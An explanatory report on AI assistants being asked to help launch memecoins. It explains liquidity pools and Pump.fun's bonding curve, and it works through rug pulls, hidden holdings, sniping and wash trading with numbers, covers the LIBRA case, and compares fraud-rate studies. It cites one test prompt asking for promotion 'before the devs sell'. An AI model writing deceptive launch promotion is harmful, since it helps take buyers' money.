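# AI assistance with speculative crypto tokens and memecoin launches

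## What is a memecoin, and what is an AI assistant asked to do in launching one?

A memecoin is a crypto token themed on a joke, a character or a trend, with little or no use beyond trading and belonging to the community around it. The first was Dogecoin, created as a joke in 2013. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (Mongardini and Mei, 2025) puts the value of all memecoins at over $117 billion in 2024. *Pump.fun's DEX Volume Broke Above $2B* (Wahid, 2026) gives about $48 billion for 6 January 2026, though the two counts may not cover the same coins. Anyone can now make a memecoin in minutes. Selling it usually takes some writing and sometimes some code, and AI assistants (chat programs that run on language models) produce both on request.

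### Tokens, wallets and smart contracts

A token is a unit that people can hold and trade, recorded on a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single owner can quietly rewrite it. Ethereum was the first blockchain to run programs as well as record payments. Solana, a later blockchain that is cheaper to use, now hosts a large share of memecoins, and its currency is SOL.

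A short program called a smart contract usually creates the token. It sits on the blockchain and enforces the token's rules, such as who may create, move or sell it. Whether anyone can change those rules later depends on how the programmer wrote them. Nobody can pause or upgrade the core contracts of Uniswap, a trading system on Ethereum, but the creator of a new token may keep such powers over its contract.

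People hold tokens through a wallet, a program that stores the secret keys they use to approve transactions. Phantom is the usual choice on Solana, according to Kulis in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Rug Pulls*. The ledger shows a wallet's address but not its owner's name, and one person can open as many wallets as they like. In *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*, Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026) counted 2.6 million trading addresses on one Solana platform in a month and warned that the number of people was probably lower.

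### Memecoins and tokens that claim a use

In March 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published categories for crypto assets in *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026). It describes a memecoin as an asset that draws on memes, characters, current events or trends, and whose creator tries to gather an enthusiastic online community to buy and trade it. Supply and demand set its value.

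Other tokens are presented as having a practical use. Some are used to pay fees on a working network. Governance tokens such as AAVE let holders vote on changes to a piece of financial software. Charltons Quantum, a legal commentary on the new categories, also lists memberships, credentials and identity badges as tokens with a practical function.

The boundary between memecoins and tokens with a use is not fixed. The SEC and CFTC list WIF, a coin about a dog in a hat, as a collectible, but they classify Dogecoin and Shiba Inu as digital commodities because each derives value from a working system. Holders can also invent a use for a memecoin, for instance by admitting only holders to a chatroom. These categories affect a token's legal status, but for someone writing about a token, the practical difference is in what buyers are promised. A creator who says that a coin will buy items in a forthcoming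 game is promising buyers that game, which is much more than a creator promises by saying that the coin does nothing.

Many memecoin creators say that their coin does nothing. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, which the March 2026 interpretation superseded, listed the usual disclaimers: the coin has no function, nobody intends to work for the holders' profit, and buyers may lose everything they put in.

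### From the idea to the contract

A memecoin, such as a fictional one called OTTER, starts with a name, a ticker (the short trading symbol), a picture and a line or two of story. Creators borrow from earlier successes. Mongardini and Mei found "dog" in 7.24% of the names of established memecoins, "cat" in 6.92% and "AI" in 4.96%. At this stage a person may ask an assistant for twenty possible names, a logo, or a backstory for the otter.

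OTTER's creator can then create the token by writing a smart contract and deploying it on a blockchain. They may ask an assistant for the code, tests, a deployment script, or an explanation of a contract they found elsewhere. Whoever writes the contract chooses the total supply, whether more tokens can be created later, and whether transfers carry a fee or a restriction.

The easier route is a launchpad, a website that lets anyone create and list a token in minutes without writing code. Pump.fun, on Solana, is the best documented. According to Built In, its form requires only a name, a ticker, an image and a short description. Every Pump.fun token uses the same contract, so creators don't write their own rules. Some people still want code to automate the process, and skills.sh, a directory of instruction packages for AI coding assistants, includes one on creating and trading Pump.fun coins.

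On the social network Farcaster, users can create a token without filling in a form. They post a name and description and tag a bot called Clanker, which makes the token and opens a market for it. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025) counted 280,678 memecoins from Clanker between its launch in November 2024 and 5 June 2025.

### The liquidity pool and its price

A stock exchange matches each buyer with a seller. Most new tokens trade against a liquidity pool instead, a shared reserve of the token and an established currency, against which people buy and sell at a price set by formula. Anyone who deposits into the pool receives a claim on a share of it, and can normally use that claim to take the share out again. The common formula is the constant-product rule:

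SOL in pool × tokens in pool = constant

The price of one token at any moment is the SOL in the pool divided by the tokens in the pool.

Suppose OTTER's creator opens a pool with 100 SOL and 100 million OTTER. One token then costs 0.000001 SOL, and the constant is 10 billion. Buyers now add 300 SOL, which brings the pool to 400 SOL. For the product to stay at 10 billion, the pool must hold 25 million tokens, so the buyers have received the other 75 million. The price is now 400 divided by 25 million, or 0.000016 SOL, sixteen times the starting price. (These figures ignore fees.) Split into three equal purchases, the rise looks like this:

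| SOL added so far | SOL in pool | OTTER in pool | OTTER bought with the latest 100 SOL | Price in SOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 million | – | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 200 | 50 million | 50 million | 0.000004 |
| 200 | 300 | 33.3 million | 16.7 million | 0.000009 |
| 300 | 400 | 25 million | 8.3 million | 0.000016 |

The third buyer pays as much as the first and gets a sixth as many tokens. At the latest price the buyers' 75 million tokens are worth 1,200 SOL on paper, but if all three sold, the pool would pay out only the 300 SOL they put in, and each buyer's share would depend on the order in which they sold. If the first buyer sold first, they would collect about 267 SOL for their 100, and the other two would share the remaining 33 after paying 200, even though nobody had lied or broken a rule.

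People ask assistants to calculate how much SOL to deposit, what share of the supply to put in the pool, and how far a purchase of a given size would move the price. They may also ask for a script that opens the pool.

### The launchpad's bonding curve

Pump.fun doesn't require the creator to deposit liquidity. It advertises its coins as instantly tradable, with "no liquidity to seed, no presales, no team allocations". A bonding curve makes this possible by applying the constant-product rule to a reserve that is partly virtual.

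According to Marino and colleagues, each launch creates one billion tokens. The pricing formula starts as though the pool held 30 SOL and 1.073 billion tokens, although it holds no SOL yet and only 793.1 million tokens are for sale. Each purchase raises the price. Once buyers have paid in 85 SOL, the tokens for sale have run out and the price has risen nearly fifteenfold. The token then "graduates", which means that the 85 SOL and the 206.9 million tokens held back go into an ordinary liquidity pool on Pump.fun's own exchange, at the same price. According to the skills.sh package, the platform then destroys the claims on that pool so that nobody can withdraw the reserve.

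Creating a coin on Pump.fun costs almost nothing. *Transaction Fees on Pump.fun*, the platform's help page by Fire Doji, as it stood in May 2026, lists the price as zero, or 0.025 SOL if the creator also buys some of the coin. Pump.fun charged 0.02 SOL per coin until August 2024 and, according to Blockworks' *Pump.fun (Bonding Curve)*, dropped a 6 SOL graduation fee in 2025. The platform earns its money from trading. Each trade before graduation carries a 1.25% fee, of which 0.95% goes to Pump.fun and 0.30% to the coin's creator, so a creator can make a little from other people's trades without selling any tokens.

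Because entry is so cheap, people create tokens in very large numbers. Marino and colleagues found that 243,123 addresses created 655,770 tokens on Pump.fun in September 2025, nearly 22,000 a day. Only 4,338 of those tokens graduated, about one in 150. A much lower graduation rate circulated widely in 2026, but Kamat (2026) withdrew it in *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"* after realising that the software behind it had monitored most tokens closely only in their first few minutes. Trading on the platform reached $2.03 billion on 6 January 2026, which Wahid reported as a record at the time.

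### Website, white paper and announcement

OTTER can now be traded, but nobody has heard of it. Developers usually publicize a token with a website, and more ambitious projects add a white paper, which describes the token, its purpose and supply, the team, and the risks. If the developers say the token has a use, the white paper explains how the system will work and often includes a roadmap, a dated list of what the team plans to build. A memecoin's white paper may be a page of jokes followed by the token's supply.

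A person may ask an assistant to turn rough notes into a white paper, draft the roadmap or risk section, write the team's biographies, or build the website. The wording can matter a good deal. The law firm Croke Fairchild, in its client note *SEC/CFTC Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* (2026), urges anyone with a launch pending to consult a lawyer before finalising white papers, roadmaps or marketing materials.

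*MemeChain* (2026), a dataset of 34,988 memecoins, shows that a significant portion launched with no web presence and that many of the websites that did exist went dead soon after trading began. This pattern is equally consistent with a fraud whose organisers have left and a joke that didn't catch on.

The announcement gives the public the token's name, where to buy it, and its contract address, which buyers need because anyone can launch another coin under the same name. A user might ask the assistant for a social media post, a thread, a press release or a translation, with or without a disclaimer.

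### Community channels and listings

A memecoin depends on attention, so its creator needs a place for buyers to gather, most often a Telegram or Discord group. Kulis describes promotion through such groups, paid influencers, and social media accounts that exist only to spread a token's address. Users may ask an assistant to write a welcome message, group rules, answers to common questions, a week of daily posts, or thirty short comments in thirty different voices.

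This may be most of the work involved in a memecoin. The SEC staff's example of what promoters do was hyping the coin online and getting it onto trading platforms.

The last step is getting the coin listed, which is why some creators make a website. Mongardini and Mei describe two kinds of listing site. DexScreener, which tracks new tokens, adds each one automatically once its pool exists and someone has traded it. CoinMarketCap and CoinGecko, the better-known directories, require a working website and a listing on an exchange they already follow. A person may ask the assistant to help with the application form or write a short description of the coin to go with it.

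### The same four products

Apart from names, pictures and arithmetic, nearly all of these requests are for a white paper, an announcement, community posts or code. Someone who launches OTTER for fun may want all four. A creator who plans to draw buyers in and then empty the pool or sell them a hidden stock of tokens may want them too, because that plan works only while the launch looks like any other. The two launches differ in whether the statements are true and in what the creator intends to do with the tokens and the pool, but a request for a launch post might not mention either.

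Requests to promote a memecoin occasionally reveal that its developers plan to sell. *HarmProfile* (2026), a study of harmful answers from language models, includes a test request for a Telegram script that will get people to buy "before the devs sell". Most people with such a plan would presumably leave those four words out, and the assistant would see only a request to promote a memecoin.

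## How do rug pulls and pump-and-dumps take buyers' money?

A promoter can take buyers' money by removing the liquidity pool or by selling tokens into it. The National Law Review's account of a lawsuit against Uniswap calls removing the pool a "rug pull" and uses "pump-and-dump" for an issuer who acquires a large holding, drives up the price and sells. Other writers use "rug pull" more loosely, for any launch whose creators take the money or leave buyers with a token they can't sell, sometimes because the contract blocks sales.

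### Withdrawing the pool

After buyers have put 300 SOL into OTTER, the pool holds 400 SOL and 25 million tokens, and the buyers hold the other 75 million. The promoter who opened the pool still owns the claim on it. He redeems the claim and receives the 25 million tokens and all 400 SOL, 100 of which he had put in himself. The buyers still have their OTTER, but they have no pool to sell it into, so they can recover nothing.

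A promoter can do all of this in a single transaction. He can give up that power by destroying his claim, as Pump.fun does for tokens that graduate, or by locking it in a contract until a set date. Anyone can check the ledger to see whether he has, but a buyer in a hurry may believe a post that says "liquidity locked".

### Selling a hidden holding

A locked pool doesn't protect buyers from a promoter who holds a large stock of tokens. Suppose OTTER's promoter has destroyed his claim on the pool, but he created 200 million tokens and kept 100 million in wallets that nobody connects with him. He sells all 100 million. The pool then holds 125 million tokens, so by the constant-product rule it must hold 80 SOL. The promoter has received the other 320. The price has fallen 96%, to 0.00000064 SOL. If every buyer then sells, they get 30 SOL between them, and the last 50 SOL stays in the pool for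 good.

| What happens after buyers put in 300 SOL | Promoter receives | Price in SOL | Buyers can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyers all sell and the promoter does nothing | 0 SOL | 0.000001 | 300 SOL |
| The promoter sells 100 million hidden tokens | 320 SOL | 0.00000064 | 30 SOL |
| The promoter withdraws the pool | 400 SOL | No market | 0 SOL |

Because the ledger shows the total supply, the promoter can't easily hide the tokens, so he hides who owns them. Mongardini and Mei describe creators who spread a holding across new wallets or "airdrop" tokens (give them away) to addresses they control. Airdrops are also an ordinary form of promotion, so finding one proves little until someone works out who controls the receiving wallets.

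### Buying first through linked wallets

On a launchpad that gives the team no tokens, a promoter can still acquire a holding by buying before anyone else, through wallets that appear to belong to strangers. The first OTTER buyer turned 100 SOL into 267 by selling first. A promoter who controls the first wallet to buy takes much less risk than an ordinary early buyer, because he knows when trading will start and when the announcement will go out.

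Traders call buying in the first moments of a launch "sniping" and usually use a program to do it. A creator can buy before any outsider by using a bundle, a group of transactions that the blockchain processes in a fixed order. One transaction opens the pool and the next ones buy from it. Mongardini and Mei studied 707 memecoins whose prices more than doubled over three months and found bundled purchases in 133 of them, covering 15.7% of the supply on average. A creator who buys this way can truthfully say that he set no tokens aside for himself, and buyers wrongly conclude that he holds none.

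### Faking demand with wash trades

A token that nobody trades doesn't attract buyers, so some promoters trade with themselves. Suppose OTTER's promoter spends 100 SOL on tokens from the pool and immediately sells them back. Ignoring fees, he gets his 100 SOL back and the price returns to where it was, but websites that track tokens now show 200 SOL of trading. At Pump.fun's 1.25% fee, the two trades would cost him about 2.5 SOL.

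Mongardini and Mei looked for this pattern in their 707 coins. They first picked out 3,264 suspicious cases, days when a coin's trading volume rose more than 500% while its price moved less than 5%. They then looked for wallets that had bought and sold nearly equal amounts of the same token on the same day. This test, one of several, confirmed 958 of the cases. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and an automated trader that ends the day holding none of the token could look much the same.

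Promoters can also fake a price. In a pool that holds only 1 SOL, spending 1 SOL on the token quadruples its price and its market value on paper. Mongardini and Mei examined 47 memecoins with reported market values above $1 billion and found that more than half had less than $1,000 of liquidity.

Outsiders lose money to faked trading activity only if they respond to it by buying. Among the high-return coins in which Mongardini and Mei identified a pump-and-dump or rug pull, 62.9% had earlier gone through wash trading or artificial price inflation.

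### Abandoning the token slowly

A promoter with a hidden holding can sell it gradually. If nobody else trades in the meantime, OTTER's promoter gets the same 320 SOL whether he sells his 100 million tokens in one sale or in fifty. He gets more by waiting if new buyers keep arriving. For example, if he sells half, newcomers put in another 100 SOL, and he then sells the rest, he collects about 392 SOL in total. About 72 of the newcomers' 100 SOL has gone to him.

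A promoter can also sell gradually, so that buyers never see a single crash. He posts about a forthcoming partnership or a delayed update while he sells, then posts less often and eventually stops. Outsiders find it hard to tell this from a creator losing interest. Mongardini and Mei found 6,462 memecoins, about a third of those they tracked, that had no trades for three months even though their pools were still open. Nobody had emptied those pools, but the creators may already have sold their own tokens.

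### Which steps depend on words

Withdrawing a pool's liquidity, selling a holding, sniping a launch and wash trading are all transactions, which may need a script but not a white paper or a post. A promoter can even hide his holding without writing anything, by splitting it among wallets.

The promoter's statements help bring the 300 SOL into the pool, because buyers need to hear of OTTER and have a reason to want it. Cautious buyers will also ask who holds the supply, whether the pool is locked and what the money is for. A false answer to any of these questions can persuade them to buy when the truth would have put them off. In a slow abandonment, further false statements persuade buyers to keep their tokens while the promoter sells.

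An assistant's text therefore matters most before buyers put their money in and, in the slow version, while that money is being drained. It matters less when the promoter also has faked trading volume or a famous supporter, since either can help persuade buyers. In 2025 one short post from a head of state was enough to persuade them.

### The LIBRA token

On 14 February 2025 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promoted a new Solana token called LIBRA on X. Hayden Davis, an American who runs a company called Kelsier, was among those behind the token and described himself as its "launch adviser". According to Baker McKenzie's *The Controversy Surrounding Argentine President Javier Milei and the LIBRA Token* (2025), Milei's post presented the project as a promising investment that would support small and mid-sized Argentine businesses. The post also gave the token's contract address.

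Søndergaard (2025), in *LIBRA*, a study for the blockchain analytics company Nansen, reconstructed the evening from the ledger. The token was created at 21:38 UTC. Milei posted at 22:01, and snipers began buying at the same moment. The price peaked at $4.55 at 22:44 and immediately began to fall. LIBRA's market value peaked at more than $4.5 billion and fell about 95% within hours, according to The Block's *Argentine judge clears Milei and 10 others in LIBRA case* (2026). Milei deleted the post later that night and said he hadn't known the details of the project.

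One wallet bought 12.3 million LIBRA for $1.7 million at 22:01, or about 14 cents each. It passed the tokens to seven other wallets, which sold them at intervals. Two other wallets bought at about 22:01 and had sold everything by the peak, for a combined profit of $5.4 million. Søndergaard also reports that Kelsier openly admitted to sniping tokens it had helped launch, including LIBRA.

Søndergaard then examined the 15,431 wallets that had gained or lost more than $1,000. About 86% of them had lost money, a total of $251 million. The other 2,101 had made about $180 million, and 34 of those wallets made $125 million of that. These figures are estimates, and Nansen's method can count a transfer between wallets as a sale. Dave Portnoy, an American media personality who had known about the token before its launch, lost $6.3 million. He later received a $5 million refund, which both he and Davis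 confirmed.

Infobae's *La justicia de Estados Unidos desestimó la demanda colectiva por $LIBRA* (2026) reports that buyers who sued in New York alleged that a group of wallets withdrew 44.6 million USDC, a token worth one dollar, from one of LIBRA's pools between 14 and 16 February. The Block, citing blockchain analysts, reports that eight wallets tied to the team cashed out a total of $107 million. If these accounts are right, LIBRA involved both sniping by insiders and a withdrawal of liquidity.

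### The promoters' defence in New York

In *Hurlock v. Kelsier Ventures*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York temporarily froze LIBRA proceeds in May 2025, including about $110 million that the court described as under Davis's control. Judge Jennifer Rochon found that the buyers had raised serious questions, but she had not yet heard from the defendants.

Davis's lawyer argued at a hearing on 19 August that more than 97% of memecoins crash and fail right away, so everyone who buys one is a speculator who accepts the risk, according to the court's transcript of *Hurlock v. Kelsier Ventures* (2025). He said the lead plaintiff, who had lost about $60, had relied on Milei's support for the token, which was real, and had not identified any statement by Davis that he relied on. He also said that the money hadn't moved and that Davis still intended to use it for Argentine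 businesses if he could.

The defence is strongest on reliance, because a buyer who claims to have been deceived normally has to say which statement deceived him. Its other two points are hard to reconcile. Someone who buys a pure gamble expects nothing from the promoter, but a promoter who raises money for Argentine businesses is making a promise about how he will spend it. Cahill (2025), the law firm for Davis's co-defendant Ben Chow, wrote that Davis had marketed LIBRA as a way to raise funds for those businesses. The failure rate of memecoins also has no bearing on whether insiders secretly bought first.

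Rochon lifted the freeze that day. At the end of September 2026 she dismissed the whole case. According to Infobae, she had no jurisdiction over Davis and his relatives, and the buyers hadn't alleged enough facts against Chow, a co-founder of the exchange that hosted the pool. The buyers had also sued under RICO, a US law against organised crime that requires a lasting pattern of offences, but the six months they described were too short. She did not decide whether there had been fraud. A crypto lawyer quoted in Protos' *Burwick Law loses LIBRA lawsuit against Hayden Davis* warned against reading the ruling as a sign that memecoins are legal.

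### The Argentine case

The US Justice Department turned down an Argentine request for account records. The department wrote in its letter that an aggressive social media campaign and a politician's viral post are not enough on their own to show that falsehoods induced people to invest, according to Análisis' *El Departamento de Justicia de Estados Unidos no ve que en el caso $LIBRA...* (2026).

In Buenos Aires, Judge Marcelo Martínez de Giorgi reached a similar conclusion on 23 October 2026. He dismissed the criminal case against Milei, Davis and nine others at the prosecutor's request, finding no "criminally relevant deception". According to The Block, he reasoned that a promoter's fame and the publicity around a launch do not by themselves amount to a fraudulent scheme. Investigators had searched the phone of one defendant, the lobbyist Mauricio Novelli, and found a note that reportedly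 described payments totalling $5 million, but they couldn't establish that he had sent it to anyone.

None of the 11 people gave a formal statement as a suspect during the investigation. The ruling doesn't mention the report of a congressional commission, which concluded in November 2025 that Milei gave the project "essential collaboration". Opposition lawmakers also questioned Milei's appointment of the judge's wife to a federal court, which he signed in July after the Senate approved it.

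The dismissal isn't final. Five investors whom the judge removed from the case in July are asking a higher court to let them back in so that they can challenge the dismissal. Their appeal was still pending on 24 November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Argentina Judges Stay on Milei Crypto Case* (2026), an article by the outlet's automated newsroom. No court has yet found that anyone committed fraud in the launch of LIBRA. The ledger shows when wallets bought and sold and roughly how much they made, but the legal dispute is largely about what people said, knew and intended.

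### Telling fraud from failure and open gambling

A token can lose nearly all its value even if nobody lied. If OTTER's buyers get bored and sell, the price returns to 0.000001 SOL, a fall of 94%, compared with 96% after the promoter's hidden sale. The two falls would look almost the same on a price chart, especially if the buyers all sold on the same afternoon, but the SOL goes to different people. When the buyers leave on their own, they get the 300 SOL back, though unevenly, and the promoter gets nothing from their sales. He might later close the pool and take back his own 100 SOL, which would also appear on the ledger as a withdrawal of liquidity.

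The constant-product rule can make a few early buyers win and most people lose on its own, as with OTTER's first three buyers, so that outcome does not prove fraud. Donald Trump's memecoin had a similar split. Fortune (2026), citing a Nansen report, says that fewer than 500,000 people made money on it, mostly those who bought in the first hours, while most retail buyers lost.

A coin can be open gambling even if its promoter dumps his tokens. Suppose OTTER's creator announces on the first day that he holds 100 million tokens, that the coin does nothing, and that he will sell whenever he likes. If people still put in 300 SOL and he sells, he collects the same 320 SOL and they lose just as much. People may think badly of him, but he hasn't deceived them about his holding. Fewer people would probably buy after such an announcement, which is why a dishonest promoter would leave it out.

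To identify fraud, then, one has to look for a false statement or deliberate concealment that led people to buy. Some claims are easy to check, such as "The pool is locked", because the ledger shows whether it was locked on the day someone posted the claim. "The team holds no tokens" is harder to check, because someone has to link the wallets to their owners.

Promises about the future are the hardest to judge. A creator who writes that OTTER will fund an animal shelter may mean it, sell some tokens to pay for the work, and give up when the price collapses. Another may write the same sentence with no intention of paying the shelter. Evidence that can help tell the two apart appears only after the promise is written. It may include wallets opened minutes before the launch, sales made while the creator was urging others to hold, or money that never reached the shelter.

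## How many token launches are fraudulent, and who loses?

Published estimates of the share of new tokens that are fraudulent range from about 30% to nearly 99%. Fraud depends on what a creator said and intended, which researchers can't determine from the ledger for millions of tokens. They instead look for events the ledger does record, such as an emptied pool, a price crash or a long period of inactivity, and treat these as signs of fraud. Much of the variation in estimates comes from which sign researchers choose and which tokens they study.

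### Manipulation among the best performers

Mongardini and Mei followed the prices of 20,327 memecoins for three months from October 2024 and examined the 707 that more than doubled. They found signs of manipulation or suspicious ownership in 584 of them (82.6%).

Of the 707 coins, 282 showed wash trading and 40 showed price inflation through small purchases in a pool with little liquidity. Eleven coins had both, so 311 coins (44%) had evidence of faked activity. Another 273 were flagged only for what the study calls an anomaly, most often that the ten largest holders owned more than 30% of the supply. Concentrated ownership makes manipulation easier, but a coin whose creator openly keeps half the supply would also be flagged.

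Mongardini and Mei then looked for schemes that took buyers' money and extended the price data to March 2025. They found two rug pulls and 60 coins with a pump-and-dump, which is 8.8% of the sample. Their thresholds were strict. A rug pull, for example, required the price to fall by more than 99% in a day and trading to then stop almost completely.

So the rate for the same 707 coins is 83%, 44% or 9%, depending on the definition. None of these rates applies to memecoins in general. A coin whose creator emptied the pool in the first hour could hardly have doubled in price over three months, so the sample leaves out the quickest frauds. It probably also overrepresents manipulated coins, since manipulation is one way to make a price double.

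Sampling only coins that ended badly biases the results in the opposite direction. Mongardini and Mei also examined 124 memecoins that CoinMarketCap and CoinGecko had delisted, and found a rug pull or pump-and-dump in 30 of them (24%).

### Dead tokens counted as frauds

The highest figure comes from Solidus Labs' *The 2025 Rug Pull Report* (2025), which says about 98.7% of Pump.fun tokens (98.6% elsewhere in the report) have characteristics of pump-and-dumps or rug pulls. According to the appendix, the company took the more than 7 million tokens that were created before April 2025 and had traded at least five times, then excluded those that had graduated to Raydium, another Solana exchange. Only 97,000 of the rest still had more than $1,000 in their pools, and Solidus Labs counted all the others as frauds.

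This test doesn't take into account what the creator did. Every Pump.fun token starts with an empty reserve, so a coin that three friends traded five times and then forgot would count as a fraud. Excluding graduated tokens also removes the most successful ones. The 98.6% figure is a reasonable measure of how many tokens fail, but not of how many are fraudulent.

Solidus Labs has a commercial interest in a high number, because its report advertises Token Sniffer, the company's product for detecting rug pulls. Pump.fun has an interest in a low one, because it earns a fee on every trade. Benzinga's *98% Of Pump.fun Tokens Are Frauds* reports that Pump.fun denied the allegations.

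*Catching the Rug* (Li, Nott-Whaley and colleagues, 2026) applied a different rule to 6.4 million Solana tokens launched between November 2024 and June 2025. It labelled a token a rug pull if, by the end of its first hour, the value in its pool had fallen 99% or it had spent more than 80% of its lifetime without a trade. In the test data, 61% of 4.8 million Pump.fun tokens met the rule, as did 82% of about 53,500 tokens on Raydium. The full rates would be higher, because the researchers removed tokens that collapsed in the first five minutes of trading, the period they used to predict later collapses.

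The idleness half of the rule flags many tokens that failed without fraud. An hour after launch, a token that traded for only its first ten minutes has been idle for 83% of its life. *Catching the Rug* describes a rug pull as a fraud in which developers abandon their project, but neither half of the rule checks what the developers did.

A rule based on price would give different results again. On Pump.fun's bonding curve, the price is proportional to the square of 30 plus the SOL that buyers have paid in. If buyers pay in 5 SOL and then all sell, the reserve falls by 100% but the price falls by only 27%. A token can't lose 90% of its price on the curve unless buyers have first paid in about 65 SOL, and most tokens never attract that much.

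### Tests that look for the creator's hand

*From Hype to Collapse* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to identifying what creators did. It examined 100,063 tokens newly issued on three Solana exchanges in the first half of 2025 and labelled 76,469 (76%) as rug pulls. It excluded tokens that had never moved beyond Pump.fun, calling them "obviously fraudulent" and citing the Solidus Labs figure.

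The 76% combines three patterns:

- In 15,606 cases, an address connected with the token's creation withdrew liquidity at a profit and trading then died.
- In 461 cases, the creator had kept the power to freeze holders' accounts and someone's account was frozen.
- The remaining 60,402 cases were pump-and-dumps, which the researchers identified mainly by a steady fall of more than 73% in the number of holders.

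The pump-and-dump rule doesn't require evidence that the creator sold anything, so it could include coins that lost their holders because buyers got bored. The rule as printed also requires the pool's token balance to fall, which is odd because selling tokens into a pool raises that balance. The first two patterns alone give a rate of 16%, which is probably too low because it leaves out every promoter who sold a hidden holding.

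Three researchers then checked a random sample of 382 labelled tokens and found one mistake, a coin that its community had revived. They judged each token largely by whether its history fitted the definition, so the low error rate shows that the team applied its rules consistently but doesn't establish that the creators meant to defraud anyone. They also checked 100 unlabelled tokens and found nine slower rug pulls that the method had missed.

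Solidus Labs reported a much higher rate of pool withdrawals, finding that someone had removed at least 90% of the liquidity at once in 93% of 388,000 Raydium pools. Chen and colleagues counted a withdrawal only if it was profitable and came from an address linked to the token's creation. The Solidus Labs appendix describes the scheme as profitable, but its test is based on the share of the pool withdrawn. It would therefore count a creator who opened a pool, attracted no buyers and took back their own deposit.

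In *Early Rug Pull Detection on Solana*, Heydaridoost, Kashani and colleagues (2026) labelled a token a rug pull if, within a day of launch, its pool's liquidity fell by more than 80%, its price fell by more than 90%, and liquidity didn't really recover over the next half hour. Of the 1,961 tokens still eligible after 12.5 minutes, 39.0% later met this definition. The rate was 35.9% for tokens still eligible after 35.5 minutes and 30.1% after 93 minutes, largely because the quickest collapses had already dropped out. Their tokens came from SolRPDS, a dataset built to study rug pulls, so these figures don't give a rate for Solana as a whole. They also warn that a positive label is "an operational outcome, not proof of intent".

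*TM-RugPull* (Shoaei, Pishdar and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest definition of fraud. A token counts as fraudulent only if it has had no meaningful liquidity, no meaningful transactions and no determinable price for at least 72 hours, and at least two independent sources, such as security firms' scam reports, support the label. A legitimate project needs more than a year of activity and no scam reports. The dataset is useful for training software to tell clear frauds from clear successes, but it can't show how common fraud is, because the team picked the 1,028 projects by hand and excluded more than 200 borderline ones. A coin launched honestly that failed after a month would fit neither group.

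| Source | Tokens examined | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidus Labs | 7 million Pump.fun tokens | Under $1,000 left in the pool | 98.6% |
| Solidus Labs | 388,000 Raydium pools | At least 90% of liquidity withdrawn at once | 93% |
| Mongardini and Mei | 707 memecoins that more than doubled | Faked activity or suspicious ownership | 82.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 53,500 Raydium tokens | Emptied pool or long idleness | 82% |
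| Chen and colleagues | 100,063 exchange-traded tokens | Any of three patterns | 76% |
| Li and colleagues | 4.8 million Pump.fun tokens | Emptied pool or long idleness | 61% |
| Heydaridoost and colleagues | 1,961 tokens from a rug-pull dataset | Lasting collapse of pool and price | 39% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same 100,063 tokens | Profitable withdrawal or frozen accounts only | 16% |
| Mongardini and Mei | The same 707 memecoins | Rug pull or pump-and-dump | 8.8% |

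### Who gains and who loses

Most traders lose, and a few wallets take most of the gains. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined tokens connected with AI-agent projects such as ai16z and Truth Terminal. About 575,000 wallets, or 62.2%, had lost money, and 259,016 had gained. The top 1% of the winners, 2,590 wallets, took $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains, an average of about $700,000 per wallet.

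Losses were more common in a group of Telegram schemes that drew people into tokens they couldn't sell. *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens* (2026) found that 86.3% of investors in these schemes lost money, about the same share as among the LIBRA wallets that Søndergaard examined. The average loss was $111.

The creators of the Telegram traps, by contrast, made money in 99.3% of operations, with an average profit of $2,721. When they failed, usually because too few people bought, they lost about $10. Because losses are rare and small, creators have an incentive to launch one token after another.

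Chen and colleagues traced at least $151 million in losses on Solana to 7,322 profiting addresses. Profits were very uneven, and addresses that took them in SOL made about 60 SOL on average but a median of only 6. Tokens labelled as rug pulls outnumbered profiting addresses ten to one, so either these addresses were behind many tokens each, or many of the supposed rug pulls earned their creators nothing that the researchers could trace.

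Some of the winners are organised buyers. Kamat (2026), in *Coordinated Sniper Cohorts on Pump.fun*, identified 1,012 persistent rings of wallets among the platform's early buyers. Copying such buyers looks profitable only under generous assumptions. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (2026) simulated trades based on their activity. The simulation made a small profit on 43 trades when it counted a sale only if a later price quote existed for the token. When it also let the trader sell back to the curve while nobody else was trading, it made 332 trades and lost half the starting money. A similar simulation, *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026), opened 947 positions, but 73% never reached the point at which it would sell, and almost all of those stagnated.

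Counts of winners and losers also treat each wallet as a separate trader. Marino and colleagues ranked Pump.fun wallets by profit and found that several of the most profitable had sold tokens but never bought any. Those tokens may have come from another wallet with the same owner. In that case, one person with a smaller gain would be counted as one large winner and one loser. This makes it hard to say what share of people lost money.

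### A rate per token and a rate per creator

One person can launch many fraudulent tokens, so there can be far more fraudulent tokens than people creating them. Chen and colleagues looked for large operations by linking addresses that had created tokens, funded pools or taken profits. They found 78 groups with a median of 48.5 tokens. Sixteen of the groups were single addresses that repeatedly launched tokens.

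Suppose 100 people launch tokens in a month. Ninety are honest and launch one token each. The other ten are frauds and launch 48 each. Of the 570 tokens launched, 480 are fraudulent.

The honest creators each ask an assistant for three things, perhaps a launch post, a short white paper and some help with code, which makes 270 requests. The number of requests from fraudsters depends on whether they each ask for two templates and reuse them for every token, or ask for a new post each time.

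| What is counted | Fraudulent | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 480 | 570 | 84% |
| Creators | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Requests, if the frauds reuse two templates each | 20 | 290 | 7% |
| Requests, if the frauds want a new post for each token | 480 | 750 | 64% |

The numbers are invented, and they probably exaggerate how much large operators matter. Chen and colleagues kept only groups with more than 50 members and tokens combined. The 78 groups averaged about 60 tokens each, so they account for roughly 4,700 of the 76,469 labelled tokens, or 6%. Smaller repeat offenders and operators who use a new wallet for each launch would widen the gap between the two rates, but the study doesn't show by how much.

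### From launches to requests

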